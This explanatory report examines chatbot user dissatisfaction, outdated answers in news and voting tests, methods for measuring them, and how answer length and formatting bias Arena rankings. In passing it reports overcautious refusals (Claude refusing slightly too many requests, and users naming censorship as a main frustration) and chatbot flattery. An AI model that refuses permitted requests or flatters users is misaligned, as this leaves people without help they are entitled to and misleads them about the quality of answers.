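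When users tried to fix a bad reply, they succeeded 58% of the time. The researchers write in their summary that 72% of dissatisfaction remained unresolved even when users tried something, which is misleading because the 72% includes cases in which users did nothing. The percentages are also inconsistent. If users tried in 66% of cases and succeeded in 58% of those, 62% of the problems remained unresolved, not 72%. Some of the paper's charts count a reply several times if it had several faults, which may explain the gap. On either figure, most problems were not resolved in the conversation, though users may have corrected the text by hand or looked the answer up elsewhere.

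The results also contradict the summary's claim that people who knew little about language models were more often dissatisfied with accuracy. Inaccuracy made up 12% of the ticks from people who rated their own knowledge as low and 17% from those who rated it as high. The low-knowledge group complained more about generic replies (27% against 18%) and pointed out errors less often (in 6% of their reactions against 19%).

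One possible reason is that users can only complain about errors they notice, and people who know how language models go wrong may check replies more carefully. The two groups may also have used ChatGPT for different tasks, and errors are easier to notice in some tasks than others. A programmer, for example, learns of a mistake at once when the code fails to run. If noticing errors is the main reason, users receive more inaccurate replies than they complain about, especially if they are inexperienced.

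### An open question in 2025

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed users of seven chatbots, including Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and received 388 responses. They asked people to describe the most frustrating limitation of AI chat models in their own words, and 170 answered. The table lists the problems they named most often. Its last column gives a 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts.

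| Frustration | Answers | Share of 170 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (invented facts or sources) | 38 | 22.4% | 17% to 29% |
| Censorship (refusals and content filters) | 26 | 15.3% | 11% to 21% |
| Losing the context of the conversation | 17 | 10.0% | 6% to 15% |
| Limits on use | 15 | 8.8% | 5% to 14% |
| Slow responses | 14 | 8.2% | 5% to 13% |
| Not following instructions | 13 | 7.6% | 5% to 13% |
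| Verbosity | 13 | 7.6% | 5% to 13% |
| Repetition | 10 | 5.9% | 3% to 10% |
| Poor reasoning | 8 | 4.7% | 2% to 9% |
| Flattery | 5 | 2.9% | 1% to 7% |

Ten of the 170 people named repetition as their main frustration, so the share among similar users could plausibly be about 3% to 10%. That range is too wide to tell whether repetition or verbosity is the more common complaint, but hallucination is well ahead of both.

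The intervals are valid only for a random sample, and this was not one. Awan and colleagues found respondents mostly through Reddit forums about AI and productivity software. Of those who gave details about themselves, four in five used a chatbot daily and half were software developers or students. Daily users reach usage limits far more often than people who use a chatbot once a month, and they have more chances to grow tired of its habits. Fewer than half of the respondents answered the question.

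The labelling adds further uncertainty because nobody repeated it independently. The researchers drew the themes from the first 50 answers, then used keywords to help apply them to the rest. One reader might label an answer such as "it keeps giving me the same wrong code after I correct it" as repetition, while another might label it as poor reasoning or failure to follow instructions. Moving three such answers into the repetition group would raise its share to 7.6%, and moving three out would lower it to 4.1%. Awan and colleagues warn that their counts are only a rough sign of what is on people's minds.

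We also can't learn much about individual chatbots from the answers, because more than four in five of these users had at least two chatbots and the question asked about AI chat models in general. The researchers say that complaints about flattery mostly concerned Claude, but only five people made them.

### Why outdated information is missing

Outdated information is not among the ten most common frustrations. At most five people mentioned it, since more would have pushed flattery off the list. It may still have been a problem, because the hallucination label covered false facts, so answers that gave an old price or named a former prime minister may have been counted there. Users also don't notice many outdated answers.

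The same survey suggests that people did care about current information, though this was clearer from what they wanted than from what annoyed them. A separate question asked which feature they most wished their chatbot had or did better. Of the 159 people who answered, 13 (8%) wanted web access with sources, which is largely a wish for up-to-date answers that users can check, and 14 wanted better factual accuracy.

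Some of the wishes also relate to repetition. Nineteen people wanted the chatbot to remember things from one conversation to the next, and 17 had complained in answer to the other question that it lost track of the context. Users have to repeat themselves when a chatbot forgets, and this was one of the main complaints about the scripted chatbot MYLO. Counting only the ten answers labelled "repetition" leaves out this problem.

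### Two different lists

Users in the GPT-3.5 study complained most about being misunderstood, while those in the 2025 survey complained most about invented facts. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that chatbots became better at understanding people and less accurate.

Much of this difference could come from the studies' questions rather than from changes in the chatbots. Kim and colleagues had people go back through their conversations and mark each bad reply, so common but minor annoyances counted every time they occurred. Awan and colleagues asked for the single most frustrating limitation, and people answering that from memory tend to think of their worst experience. The severity scores in the earlier study fit this explanation. Inaccurate replies were less common than misunderstandings but bothered people more, so GPT-3.5's users might also have put them first if asked for their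 greatest frustration.

The two studies therefore agree more than their headlines suggest. They cannot show how complaints changed between 2023 and 2025, because the models, users and questions also changed. To measure a trend, researchers would have to ask similar people the same question every year.

Complaints are also a poor guide to overall satisfaction. In the 2025 survey, users gave Claude an average of 3.80 out of 5, while ChatGPT and DeepSeek each got 3.78. Ratings seemed to depend more on what people had used before. ChatGPT scored 4.16 among people who had started with it and 2.82 among people who had tried another chatbot first. Awan and colleagues suggest that people's first chatbot sets their expectations. Many in the second group may also have had a favourite already and used ChatGPT only for occasional tasks.

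### A third of users have sworn at a chatbot

Some surveys cover what users do when a chatbot annoys them. A third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted their chatbots, according to a report described in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026), a TechRadar news story of 17 November 2026.

A figure like this counts people who have ever done something, so it can be large even if the behaviour is rare. Suppose every user has a 1 in 500 chance of insulting a chatbot in any conversation, and each has had 200 conversations. The chance of never having insulted one is 0.998^200, or about 67%, so about a third of users would have done so at least once, even though 99.8% of conversations contained no insult. The share would also rise over time, even if the chatbots didn't change, because people would have had more conversations.

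An insult doesn't reveal its cause either. It could follow a repeated sentence, a refusal, a wrong answer, or a bad day at work.

### Looking for dissatisfaction in conversation logs

Conversation logs seemed likely to avoid many of these problems. They include good conversations as well as bad, they don't rely on users' memories, and a language model can read hundreds of thousands of them. For *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o read 148,715 conversations between real users and ChatGPT, each with more than one exchange, and mark every message in which the user seemed satisfied or dissatisfied. GPT-4o found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations (9%) and 27,711 messages (4.4%). The researchers wanted to turn users' reactions into training examples for other models.

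The model could choose among nine labels for dissatisfaction. In a sample that people labelled with the same scheme, half of the dissatisfaction labels were for "revision", which covers any request to change a reply and any repeated question. Factual errors made up 19%, openly negative feedback 10%, and style 7%. None of the nine labels was for repetitive or outdated replies. The table below shows where such complaints would most likely be counted in the three studies.

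| Complaint | Kim and colleagues | Awan and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Too general or unoriginal | Its own theme | No label |
| Outdated answer | Inaccurate, or refused to answer | Not among the ten themes | Factual error, or unrealistic expectation |
| Irrelevant answer | Misunderstood what the user wanted | Not following instructions | Ignored |
| Irritating style | Format or attitude, or misunderstood | Verbosity, flattery | Style |

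The label "unrealistic expectation" applies to users who do not accept the chatbot's limits. It would cover someone who insisted on this week's news from a model whose data ended in 2021, and so would treat a complaint about the chatbot as the user's fault.

Shi and colleagues checked the model against people on 50 conversations. When it marked a message as dissatisfied, people agreed 83% of the time. However, it found only 48% of the messages that people had marked. These two percentages allow a rough correction:

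27,711 × 0.83 / 0.48 ≈ 48,000

With this correction, dissatisfaction that a careful reader could see would appear in about 7.6% of messages instead of 4.4%. The correction depends on a small sample, and the people whose labels served as the standard were not very consistent with each other. Their inter-rater agreement on dissatisfaction was 0.54, compared with 0.50 between them and the model.

Some of these messages may not express dissatisfaction. A user drafting a letter may ask for a shorter version, then a warmer one, and be happy with the chatbot throughout. Half the labels are for revisions, so the rate of dissatisfaction depends heavily on how many of those users were annoyed.

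### Users who leave without complaining

Logs also don't show dissatisfaction that users never mention. Alexa customers, for example, mostly didn't comment when a chatbot made an error. Ammari, Chen and colleagues studied unspoken dissatisfaction in the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates at a university in the north-eastern United States. The students donated 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024.

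Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, describe a student who wanted recent novels for young adults. ChatGPT recommended one that did not exist, with a plot and a publication date of January 2022, which was after ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff. When the student asked where to find the book, ChatGPT suggested bookshops and libraries. The student then asked one unrelated question and left. Students also tended to leave quietly after ChatGPT cited sources it could not back up, or when it said that its knowledge ended in September 2021. The phrase "September 2021" appears in 63 messages.

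Students' politeness could also be misleading. The researchers noticed that they often became more polite after an error, as if to coax the chatbot into working again. After a series of wrong answers to a logic quiz, one student reassured ChatGPT that "there is no issue tho". In WildFeedback's scheme, thanking the chatbot counts as a sign of satisfaction.

Counting telltale words doesn't reliably show how often students complained about ChatGPT's mistakes. The word "wrong" appears in 80 messages, some of which probably had nothing to do with those mistakes. ChatGPT's "I apologize" appears in 415, so students must have corrected it in many other ways, or it apologised when nobody had complained.

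In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted messages from students' ChatGPT conversations into 42 types and tested whether the mix in one week predicted how much a student used ChatGPT the next. Expressions of frustration, rewritten requests and inconsistent answers predicted less use, while apologies from ChatGPT predicted more. A rise of one standard deviation in apologies was followed by about 31 more interactions the next week, and a similar rise in frustration by about 12 fewer. The researchers conclude that students value having a mistake acknowledged and corrected.

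A sample of 36 students is too small to support that conclusion. ChatGPT mostly apologizes right after a student objects, so apologies and objections tend to rise and fall together, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. The researchers also cannot rule out that students write more, and receive more apologies, in the weeks around a big assignment.

The study's second analysis, of how long students kept using ChatGPT, gives the opposite result for errors. Students who received more inconsistent answers continued for longer, and their estimated risk of stopping in any given week was about 100 times lower. An effect this large is hard to believe. The analysis used 23 predictors for 36 students, which makes extreme estimates likely. It also treated each student's last donated message as the point when they stopped using ChatGPT, although many probably continued after handing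 over their data. And students with longer histories had more time to run into every kind of error. The finding that frustration precedes a week of lower use seems more reliable, because it compares one week with the next and does not depend on when the records end.

### Can a program tell when a user is dissatisfied?

WildFeedback's check measured whether a model agreed with other readers. The harder test is whether it agrees with the users themselves. Kim and colleagues' collection makes this possible because users marked the bad replies in their own conversations. In November 2026, Saito and colleagues published such a test on the English conversations in that collection. The task was to pick out, from 824 user messages, the 147 (17.8%) that came straight after a reply the user had reported as bad.

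They scored each detector by how well it ranked the messages from most to least likely to show dissatisfaction. As a detector works down its ranking, it finds more of the 147 dissatisfied messages but also raises more false alarms. Precision is the share of the messages picked so far that are correct, and the precision-recall score averages precision from the first dissatisfied message found to the last. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about 17.8%, the share of dissatisfied messages in the data.

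The best detectors reached about 33%, which is clearly better than chance but of little practical use. A detector that was right a third of the time would have to flag about 220 messages to find half of the 147, and about 150 of the 220 would be false alarms.

| What the detector read | Small model trained on these conversations | GPT-5.1 without training on them |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chatbot's reply | 32.0% | 20.3% |
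| Only the user's next message | 33.1% | 25.9% |
| Both | 33.0% | 19.9% |

GPT-5.1 is far more capable than the small model but did worse, probably because it had no examples of what these users disliked. Its performance fell almost to chance when it was given both the reply and the user's message. Saito and colleagues suspect that it mistook changes of subject for annoyance. In one case, ChatGPT explained how to build a search function and the user answered with a line of code, which GPT-5.1 wrongly classified as dissatisfaction.

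The small model did about as well when given only the chatbot's reply as when given the user's reaction. It may have learned which kinds of reply tend to disappoint people, and picked up little from the user's wording. The differences between its three scores are much smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so they do not show that the user's message added anything.

Some of the messages show why the task is so hard. One user asked for ten more unusual uses for a brick, then wrote "5 more", seemingly enjoying the list, but had marked the reply in between as bad. In Japanese conversations that the researchers collected themselves, a user told the chatbot it was wrong about a television series then on the air. An observer would surely have called this message a complaint, but the user had not marked the chatbot's reply as bad.

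The results could be either too high or too low. The researchers divided the data by message, so a detector could train on one part of a conversation and be tested on another, which may have helped it. But participants in the original study did not have to report every bad reply, so some of the apparent false alarms may be real dissatisfaction. Every conversation also contained at least one bad reply, by design. Bad replies are probably rarer in ordinary use, where a detector would then raise even more false alarms for each one it found.

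Comparing a user's message with their previous one helped detect dissatisfaction in English, where a sudden change of style could be a sign of it. One method's score rose from 20.0% to 32.8% when it had both messages. The comparison did not help consistently in Polish, Spanish or Japanese, but those samples were tiny, with only six conversations in Spanish.

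## Outdated and irrelevant answers, from fixed training data to live search

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, its training data stopped at September 2021. It was already fourteen months out of date, and the gap widened until OpenAI moved it to a newer model. Web search did not fully solve the problem. By the spring of 2025 ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity could all search the web, but when journalists asked them who the pope was, three of the four sometimes still named Francis, who had died weeks earlier.

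Training cutoffs did not explain every outdated answer. PBS reported in 2024 that four of five chatbots had wrongly said that Nevada's voters must register weeks before Election Day. Nevada had allowed same-day registration since 2019, well before the models' cutoffs. Many other states do close registration early, and the training data probably contained more pages about Nevada's old rule than its new one, which could have misled the models.

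### Irrelevant answers in 2021 and 2023

Current material does not guarantee a relevant answer either. *What's The Latest?* (Laban, Canny and Hearst, 2021) describes a chatbot that drew on about 2,000 news articles a day. When a user typed a question, a model searched the articles for a paragraph that seemed to answer it, and the chatbot showed that paragraph rather than composing an answer. Fifty-six crowdworkers each used it to read the news for eight minutes, then filled in a survey.

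Eleven of them commented that the chatbot had not answered their questions properly. Laban and colleagues write that 32% of participants found answers off-track or irrelevant, but 11 is 32% of the 34 people who left a comment and 20% of all 56 participants. The share who noticed the problem could be higher than 20%, since the other 22 people left no comment.

The problem was partly due to the questions people asked. The researchers showed some participants suggested questions, which a program chose because the articles could answer them and the conversation had not yet covered them. These participants rated the informativeness of the answers at 5.07 out of 7. People who saw no suggestions rated it at 3.64, and several of them typed something like "What can I ask?" The chatbot used the same articles for everyone, so a relevance rating partly measures how well users guess what a chatbot can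 do.

In March 2023, Capra and Arguello gave ten students a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 and an ordinary web search on the same screen (*How does AI chat change search behaviors?*, 2023). The students thought aloud as they used both for three tasks, such as learning about osmosis or choosing measures for judging a company's shares. Several said the chatbot's answers were too general, and many complained that it gave no sources. One found that rewording a question brought back much the same answer, whereas rewording a web search brought new pages. Several students therefore started with the chatbot for an overview and went to the web for detail.

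None of the reported complaints concerned outdated facts, but none of the three tasks depended on recent events, so the study provides little evidence of how well the students could spot such facts. One researcher also did all the analysis in under a week.

### How an answer can be old after a search

Suppose a chatbot with web search gets Ruth's question about when the museum opens on Sunday. It can go wrong at three points.

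A chatbot with web search may not use it. The model has to decide whether a question needs fresh information, and a question about museum opening times looks answerable from its training data. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models on questions about voting with web search switched on. Of the answers that cited no source, only a third were accurate and complete, and fewer than one in ten of the Spanish ones were. The researchers think the models had probably not searched for these answers.

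A chatbot that searches the web may still find an old page. When the BBC asked Copilot whether people should worry about bird flu, it replied that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, and its source was a BBC article from 2006. Even an accurate page can lead to a wrong answer. Arizona's permanent election law gives voters five business days after an election to fix a mismatched signature, but a temporary law changed this to five calendar days for the 2024 to 2026 elections. A chatbot that found only the permanent law would quote it correctly but give an Arizona voter a deadline that was too late. Five of the six models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested gave the old deadline.

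Finally, a chatbot may find the right page and still write what the model learned in training. When Dutch journalists asked who the current pope was, Copilot named Francis and added that he had died on 21 April 2025. In May 2025, Gemini wrote as if Donald Trump might still win a second term, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. This is probably because a retrieved page adds a few hundred words to the model's input, while its training data contained a vast number of sentences that treated the old fact as current.

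A model that has today's date wrong can also misread an up-to-date page. In June 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro called the election then under way the 2025 election in 36 of its answers to de la Fuente and colleagues.

Confusion about time can make an answer irrelevant as well as wrong. Two NASA astronauts had just spent nine months in orbit instead of eight days when Portuguese journalists asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Gemini answered about the present instead of the past, saying that no astronauts were currently stranded. It called the idea a misconception and suggested that the user might be thinking of science fiction.

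### News answers

These examples of Copilot and Gemini come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the report of a test that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from what audiences search for. The broadcasters hid the assistants' names, and 271 journalists judged 2,709 answers by the facts as they stood on the day of the answer, so no assistant lost marks because a story had since changed.

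The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), mostly because of Gemini, followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). An answer counted as significantly inaccurate if it could materially mislead a reader.

The EBU names outdated information as one of the most common accuracy problems but does not count it separately. Results for individual questions give some idea of how much it matters. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The death toll had kept rising for weeks, and the assistants drew on articles from different days. The gap does not measure outdatedness alone, however, because the questions on fast-changing topics, such as Trump's tariffs,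 also tended to be more complicated.

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier, so its two sets of results can be roughly compared. The share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, a drop very unlikely to be due to chance. The share with significant inaccuracies fell only from 31% to 25%, which could easily be chance with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The BBC also used paid versions of some assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, which may have hidden some of the improvement.

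The journalists had asked the assistants to use their own broadcaster's reports where possible, so they were judging how well a machine handled their colleagues' work. They may have been stricter than ordinary readers, but they were also much better able to spot outdated answers.

In July 2026 the EBU still quoted these figures in its call for rules on AI and news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). All the tested models have since had successors, so the 45% describes the assistants of mid-2025.

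### Voting answers

Voting rules are useful for testing whether chatbots give outdated answers because the rules change often and officials publish the dates of the changes. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that deadlines, postal ballot procedures and polling places differ between states and even precincts, and change with every election.

In an early test in January 2024, the AI Democracy Projects (2024), a collaboration between a news outlet and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study, had about 50 election officials and other experts question five models. They rated half of the answers inaccurate. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) described a test by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. Neither figure distinguishes outdated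 facts from invented ones.

De la Fuente and colleagues did separate them. For the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, they wrote 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten American states, such as "Can I vote by mail in Arizona?" They compiled full answers from official sources, then asked six models each question once in English and once in Spanish. A language model flagged possible faults, and seven analysts then sorted the answers.

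| Score | English answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | A voter could act on it |
| Incomplete or unclear | 16% | Correct at its core, but a voter could miss a step |
| Outdated | 6% | Old dates or changed laws given as current |
| Inaccurate | 6% | Wrong in some other way |

About 54 of the six models' 900 answers were outdated, or 6%, and more than half of those came from DeepSeek. A fifth of DeepSeek's 150 English answers were outdated, compared with an average of about 3% for the other five models. Spanish answers were worse overall, with only 55% accurate and complete and 18% outdated or inaccurate.

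The wording of the question also affected the answers. Utah asks postal voters for four digits of an identity number but still counts a ballot without them if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers explained the signature fallback. They also asked three broader questions about postal voting, the kind that voters who don't already know the rule will usually ask. Only 9 of those 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only 4 of the 9 explained the fallback.

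These percentages do not give the error rate for American voters in general, because the researchers chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, which makes outdated answers more likely. They also asked each question only once per language, although a model can answer correctly one day and wrongly the next.

Just before the midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, on a continuing test of seven chatbots that the consultancy Dewey Square Group runs for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example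 into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

The figures of half, 36%, 12% and 14% do not establish a trend, because the testers used different questions, models and definitions of an error.

### Developer interface or website

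Microsoft told NPR it had improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI objected to an experiment that tried to draw out a particular response, apparently NPR's separate test in which reporters pressed chatbots to suggest candidates. Anthropic disputed the method, saying that some of Claude's safeguards might not have been active because the testers had done part of their research through a developer interface.

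A developer interface lets other software send text straight to a model. The website or app that ordinary users see adds the company's own instructions, content filters and sometimes special sources of data. For instance, WTKG's *Anthropic To Add Voter Data To Claude AI Before Midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic had announced in October 2026 that it would add voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works to Claude before the midterms. If that information reached only the app, a test through the developer interface would have missed it.

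The objection is reasonable in principle. The 2024 testers wrote in the Las Vegas Sun that developer interfaces do not always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites. De la Fuente and colleagues give the same warning about their own results, since they reached five of their six models through developer interfaces. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did badly in their test too, with 64% of its answers accurate and complete, compared with 89% for GPT-5.5, but the two tests used the same method and could share its flaw.

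However, Innovating for the Public Good reports that an internal comparison found Claude's answers from the two routes comparable. Publishing both sets of answers, with the same questions asked on the same day, would let outsiders check the finding, which they currently can't do.

The dispute affects Claude's score much more than the overall score. If the seven chatbots each answered the same number of questions and Claude's true rate on the website was one in ten, like ChatGPT's, the overall rate would fall from 13.9% to about 10.6%.

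### Whether users notice

People usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they have trouble telling when the answer is outdated. Students in Capra and Arguello's study said they trusted the chatbot when it agreed with what they already knew and wanted to check it on unfamiliar subjects. The researchers worry that trust may spread from familiar information to unfamiliar information. If a chatbot gives three reasons for income inequality and a user recognises two of them, the user may well believe the third.

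People who want to check an answer do not always do so. One student who was running out of time began copying the chatbot's text straight into the notes. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links. The EBU cites a BBC survey in which just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. These surveys rely on self-reports, and none tested whether people would notice an outdated answer.

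Even users who notice outdated information may not report it, which may be one reason it was not among the main frustrations in the survey by Awan and colleagues.

Capra and Arguello's students wanted to see sources, and Reeves's *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (2026) concludes that people's trust depends on which news brands appear. Greater trust is only useful if the cited answers are more often right. De la Fuente and colleagues found that answers with no source were much worse, so a missing link is a good reason for suspicion. Among answers with links, however, the number and type of links were almost no guide to accuracy. The two most accurate models were Gemini, which cited 2,648 sources, and GPT-5.5, which cited only 867. Some links do not support the answer at all. For example, ChatGPT claimed that Francis was pope and linked to the Wikipedia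 page of the Finnish broadcaster Yle.

A source's date should be more useful than its name. A reader who saw "2006" beside the claim that a vaccine trial was under way would have doubted it. But a recent date can falsely reassure people, because a page edited last week may still contain a paragraph from three years ago. An experiment could measure both effects by showing people a mix of current and outdated answers with no source, a source, or a source and its date, and counting how many outdated answers they caught and how many current ones they wrongly rejected.

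If users rarely notice the fault, their ratings can hardly measure it. Suppose one chatbot gives outdated answers to 5% of questions and another to 15%. Users notice one outdated answer in five before they rate it, and then take two points off a five-point rating. The average ratings differ by

(0.15 − 0.05) × 0.2 × 2 = 0.04 points.

If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, researchers would need nearly 10,000 ratings of each chatbot to detect that difference reliably. If they checked the answers against the facts instead, they would need about 140 questions per chatbot, based on the formula for comparing two rates.

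### Questions with dated answers

Researchers can count outdated answers by asking about facts that change on known dates. For each question, they first write down the old value, the new value and the date of the change, and confirm the new value with whoever is responsible for it. Then they ask the chatbot on a recorded day, in a fresh conversation, through the website or app that people use. They save the whole reply, the pages it cites and whether the chatbot searched. Because replies vary, they ask each question several times.

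Each reply is scored as current if it gives the value that holds on that day, outdated if it gives an earlier value as if it still held, never true if it gives a value that has never held, and declined if it gives no value. The scheme is close to that of de la Fuente and colleagues, who also mark answers that are correct but leave out something important. The example below uses four invented facts about Ruth's town, with the questions asked on Friday 27 November 2026.

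| Question | Old value | Current value | Date of change | Reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does the museum open on Sundays? | 10 am | Noon | 6 September 2026 | 10 am | Outdated |
| Who is the mayor? | Mr Hale | Ms Osei | 11 May 2026 | Ms Osei, who took over from Mr Hale | Current |
| What does a day ticket for the bus cost? | £4.00 | £4.60 | 1 October 2026 | £5.20 | Never true |
| On which day is the library closed? | Monday | Wednesday | 2 November 2026 | Please check the library's website | Declined |

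Studies need a written rule for separating outdated answers from answers that were never true, because models can mix old and new information. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave de la Fuente and colleagues 4 November 2026 as the date of Election Day. The correct date was 3 November, and they scored the answer as inaccurate. Election Day in 2025 was 4 November, so the model may have combined the old day with the new year.

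Now suppose the researchers put 100 such questions to each of two chatbots.

| | Current | Outdated | Never true | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 50 | 10 | 5 | 35 |
| Chatbot B | 80 | 13 | 7 | 0 |

Chatbot A gave an outdated answer to 10% of the questions and Chatbot B to 13%, but A answered only 65 of the 100 questions, so 15% of its answers were outdated. A user who gets an answer from A is therefore slightly more likely to get an outdated one than a user who gets an answer from B. Researchers should publish all four counts, especially now that chatbots seldom decline to answer. The EBU quotes figures from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, showing that chatbots left 31% of its news questions unanswered in August 2024 and none a year later. Users dislike refusals, but a chatbot that never declines has to be right more often to avoid doing more harm than one that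 sometimes does.

A hundred questions are too few to rank A and B, because the confidence interval for B's 13% runs from about 8% to 21%, which easily includes A's rate.

The saved pages can show where B went wrong. It might have failed to search for 4 of its 13 outdated answers, found only an old page for 6, and found the new value but not used it for the other 3. Each cause needs a different fix. The company could make the chatbot search more often or favour newer pages, and the museum could take down its old timetable. Asking the same questions every week, starting before the change, would also show how long the chatbot takes to start giving the new answer.

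Chatbots give far more outdated answers on a test set made up only of facts that have changed than they do in ordinary use. If 4% of the questions people ask concern something that changed recently, B's 13% rate of outdated answers becomes about 0.5% of all questions, or one in 200. Both numbers are useful, but headline writers should specify which one they are using.

The same set can be used in a user study. Participants ask the questions and rate the replies, then rate them again after the researchers tell them which ones were out of date. The share of outdated answers that participants spot unaided measures how visible the fault is, and the fall in ratings shows how much they mind it once they know.

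## Answer length, formatting, tone and refusals

Companies train chatbots partly on people's preferences. A person compares two replies to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to write replies like the one the person chose. With early models, one reply often made little sense. By 2024 the leading models got most everyday requests roughly right, so people were often choosing between two acceptable answers that differed in length, layout and tone. People still tended to treat how often a model's replies were chosen as a measure of how good its answers were.

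The best-known place to cast such votes was Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor picks the better answer. In the summer of 2024 GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, came close to the top of the leaderboard, above models that most people in the field considered stronger. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* looked at its contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that GPT-4o-mini tended to use lists and line breaks, while Claude refused slightly too many requests; neither habit has much to do with factual accuracy.

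### Longer answers win more votes

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) measured the effect of answer length on the company's leaderboard, where people in the middle of a conversation compare their current model's answer with a rival's. An answer that was 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words) longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%; people could also call a tie. These are extreme differences in length, and the longer answers may also have contained more useful material.

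People also preferred answers with more Markdown, the marks that a chat window turns into headings, bold type and lists. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often sent plain text through the developer interface that Scale AI used, which lowered their rankings. People preferred answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suggests that they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought.

Tone also affects votes. Arena had a language model sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

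A company can therefore gain votes by changing its model's style. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena's leaderboard that differed from the one it had released for download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to win people's preference. The customised version was one of the models that fell noticeably when Arena adjusted its ranking for tone, emoji and formatting.

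### How a style adjustment works

Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for turning the results of many contests into one score per competitor. It gives each model a strength β and assumes that

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Two equally strong models each win half the time. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that ran the site at the time, added four measures of style to the formula:

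P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z measures how far the two answers differ in length or in the number of headings, bold passages or lists. For length, LMSYS divides the difference between the two token counts by their sum, then rescales the result. Before rescaling, answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02. Each γ is a weight for how much voters favour that feature, and LMSYS estimates the weights together with the models' strengths, β. The adjusted leaderboard ranks models by β alone, which estimates how they would do if both answers had the same style.

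Suppose models A and B are compared 100 times and only length matters, with z equal to 1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter.

| | Contests | A wins | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 80 | 50 | 62.5% |
| A's answer is shorter | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| All contests | 100 | 55 | 55% |

Without an adjustment for length, A ranks first. Let β be A's strength minus B's. The first row of the table gives β + γ = ln(50/30) = 0.51, and the second gives β − γ = ln(5/15) = −1.10, so β = −0.29 and γ = 0.80. If the answers were equally long, A would win σ(−0.29), or about 43% of contests, and B would rank first. A led before the adjustment only because it wrote the longer answer in four out of five contests.

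The result depends heavily on the 20 contests in which A's answer was shorter. If A's answers had always been longer than B's, the contests could not have separated A's strength from the effect of length. A real leaderboard has many votes on many pairs of models, but its rankings still rely on the assumption that voters' preference for length is the same for every model.

On Arena, length had the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched but differ in length by 1 on the rescaled measure, the longer one wins 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contained them.

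The table shows how some models' places changed in August 2024.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

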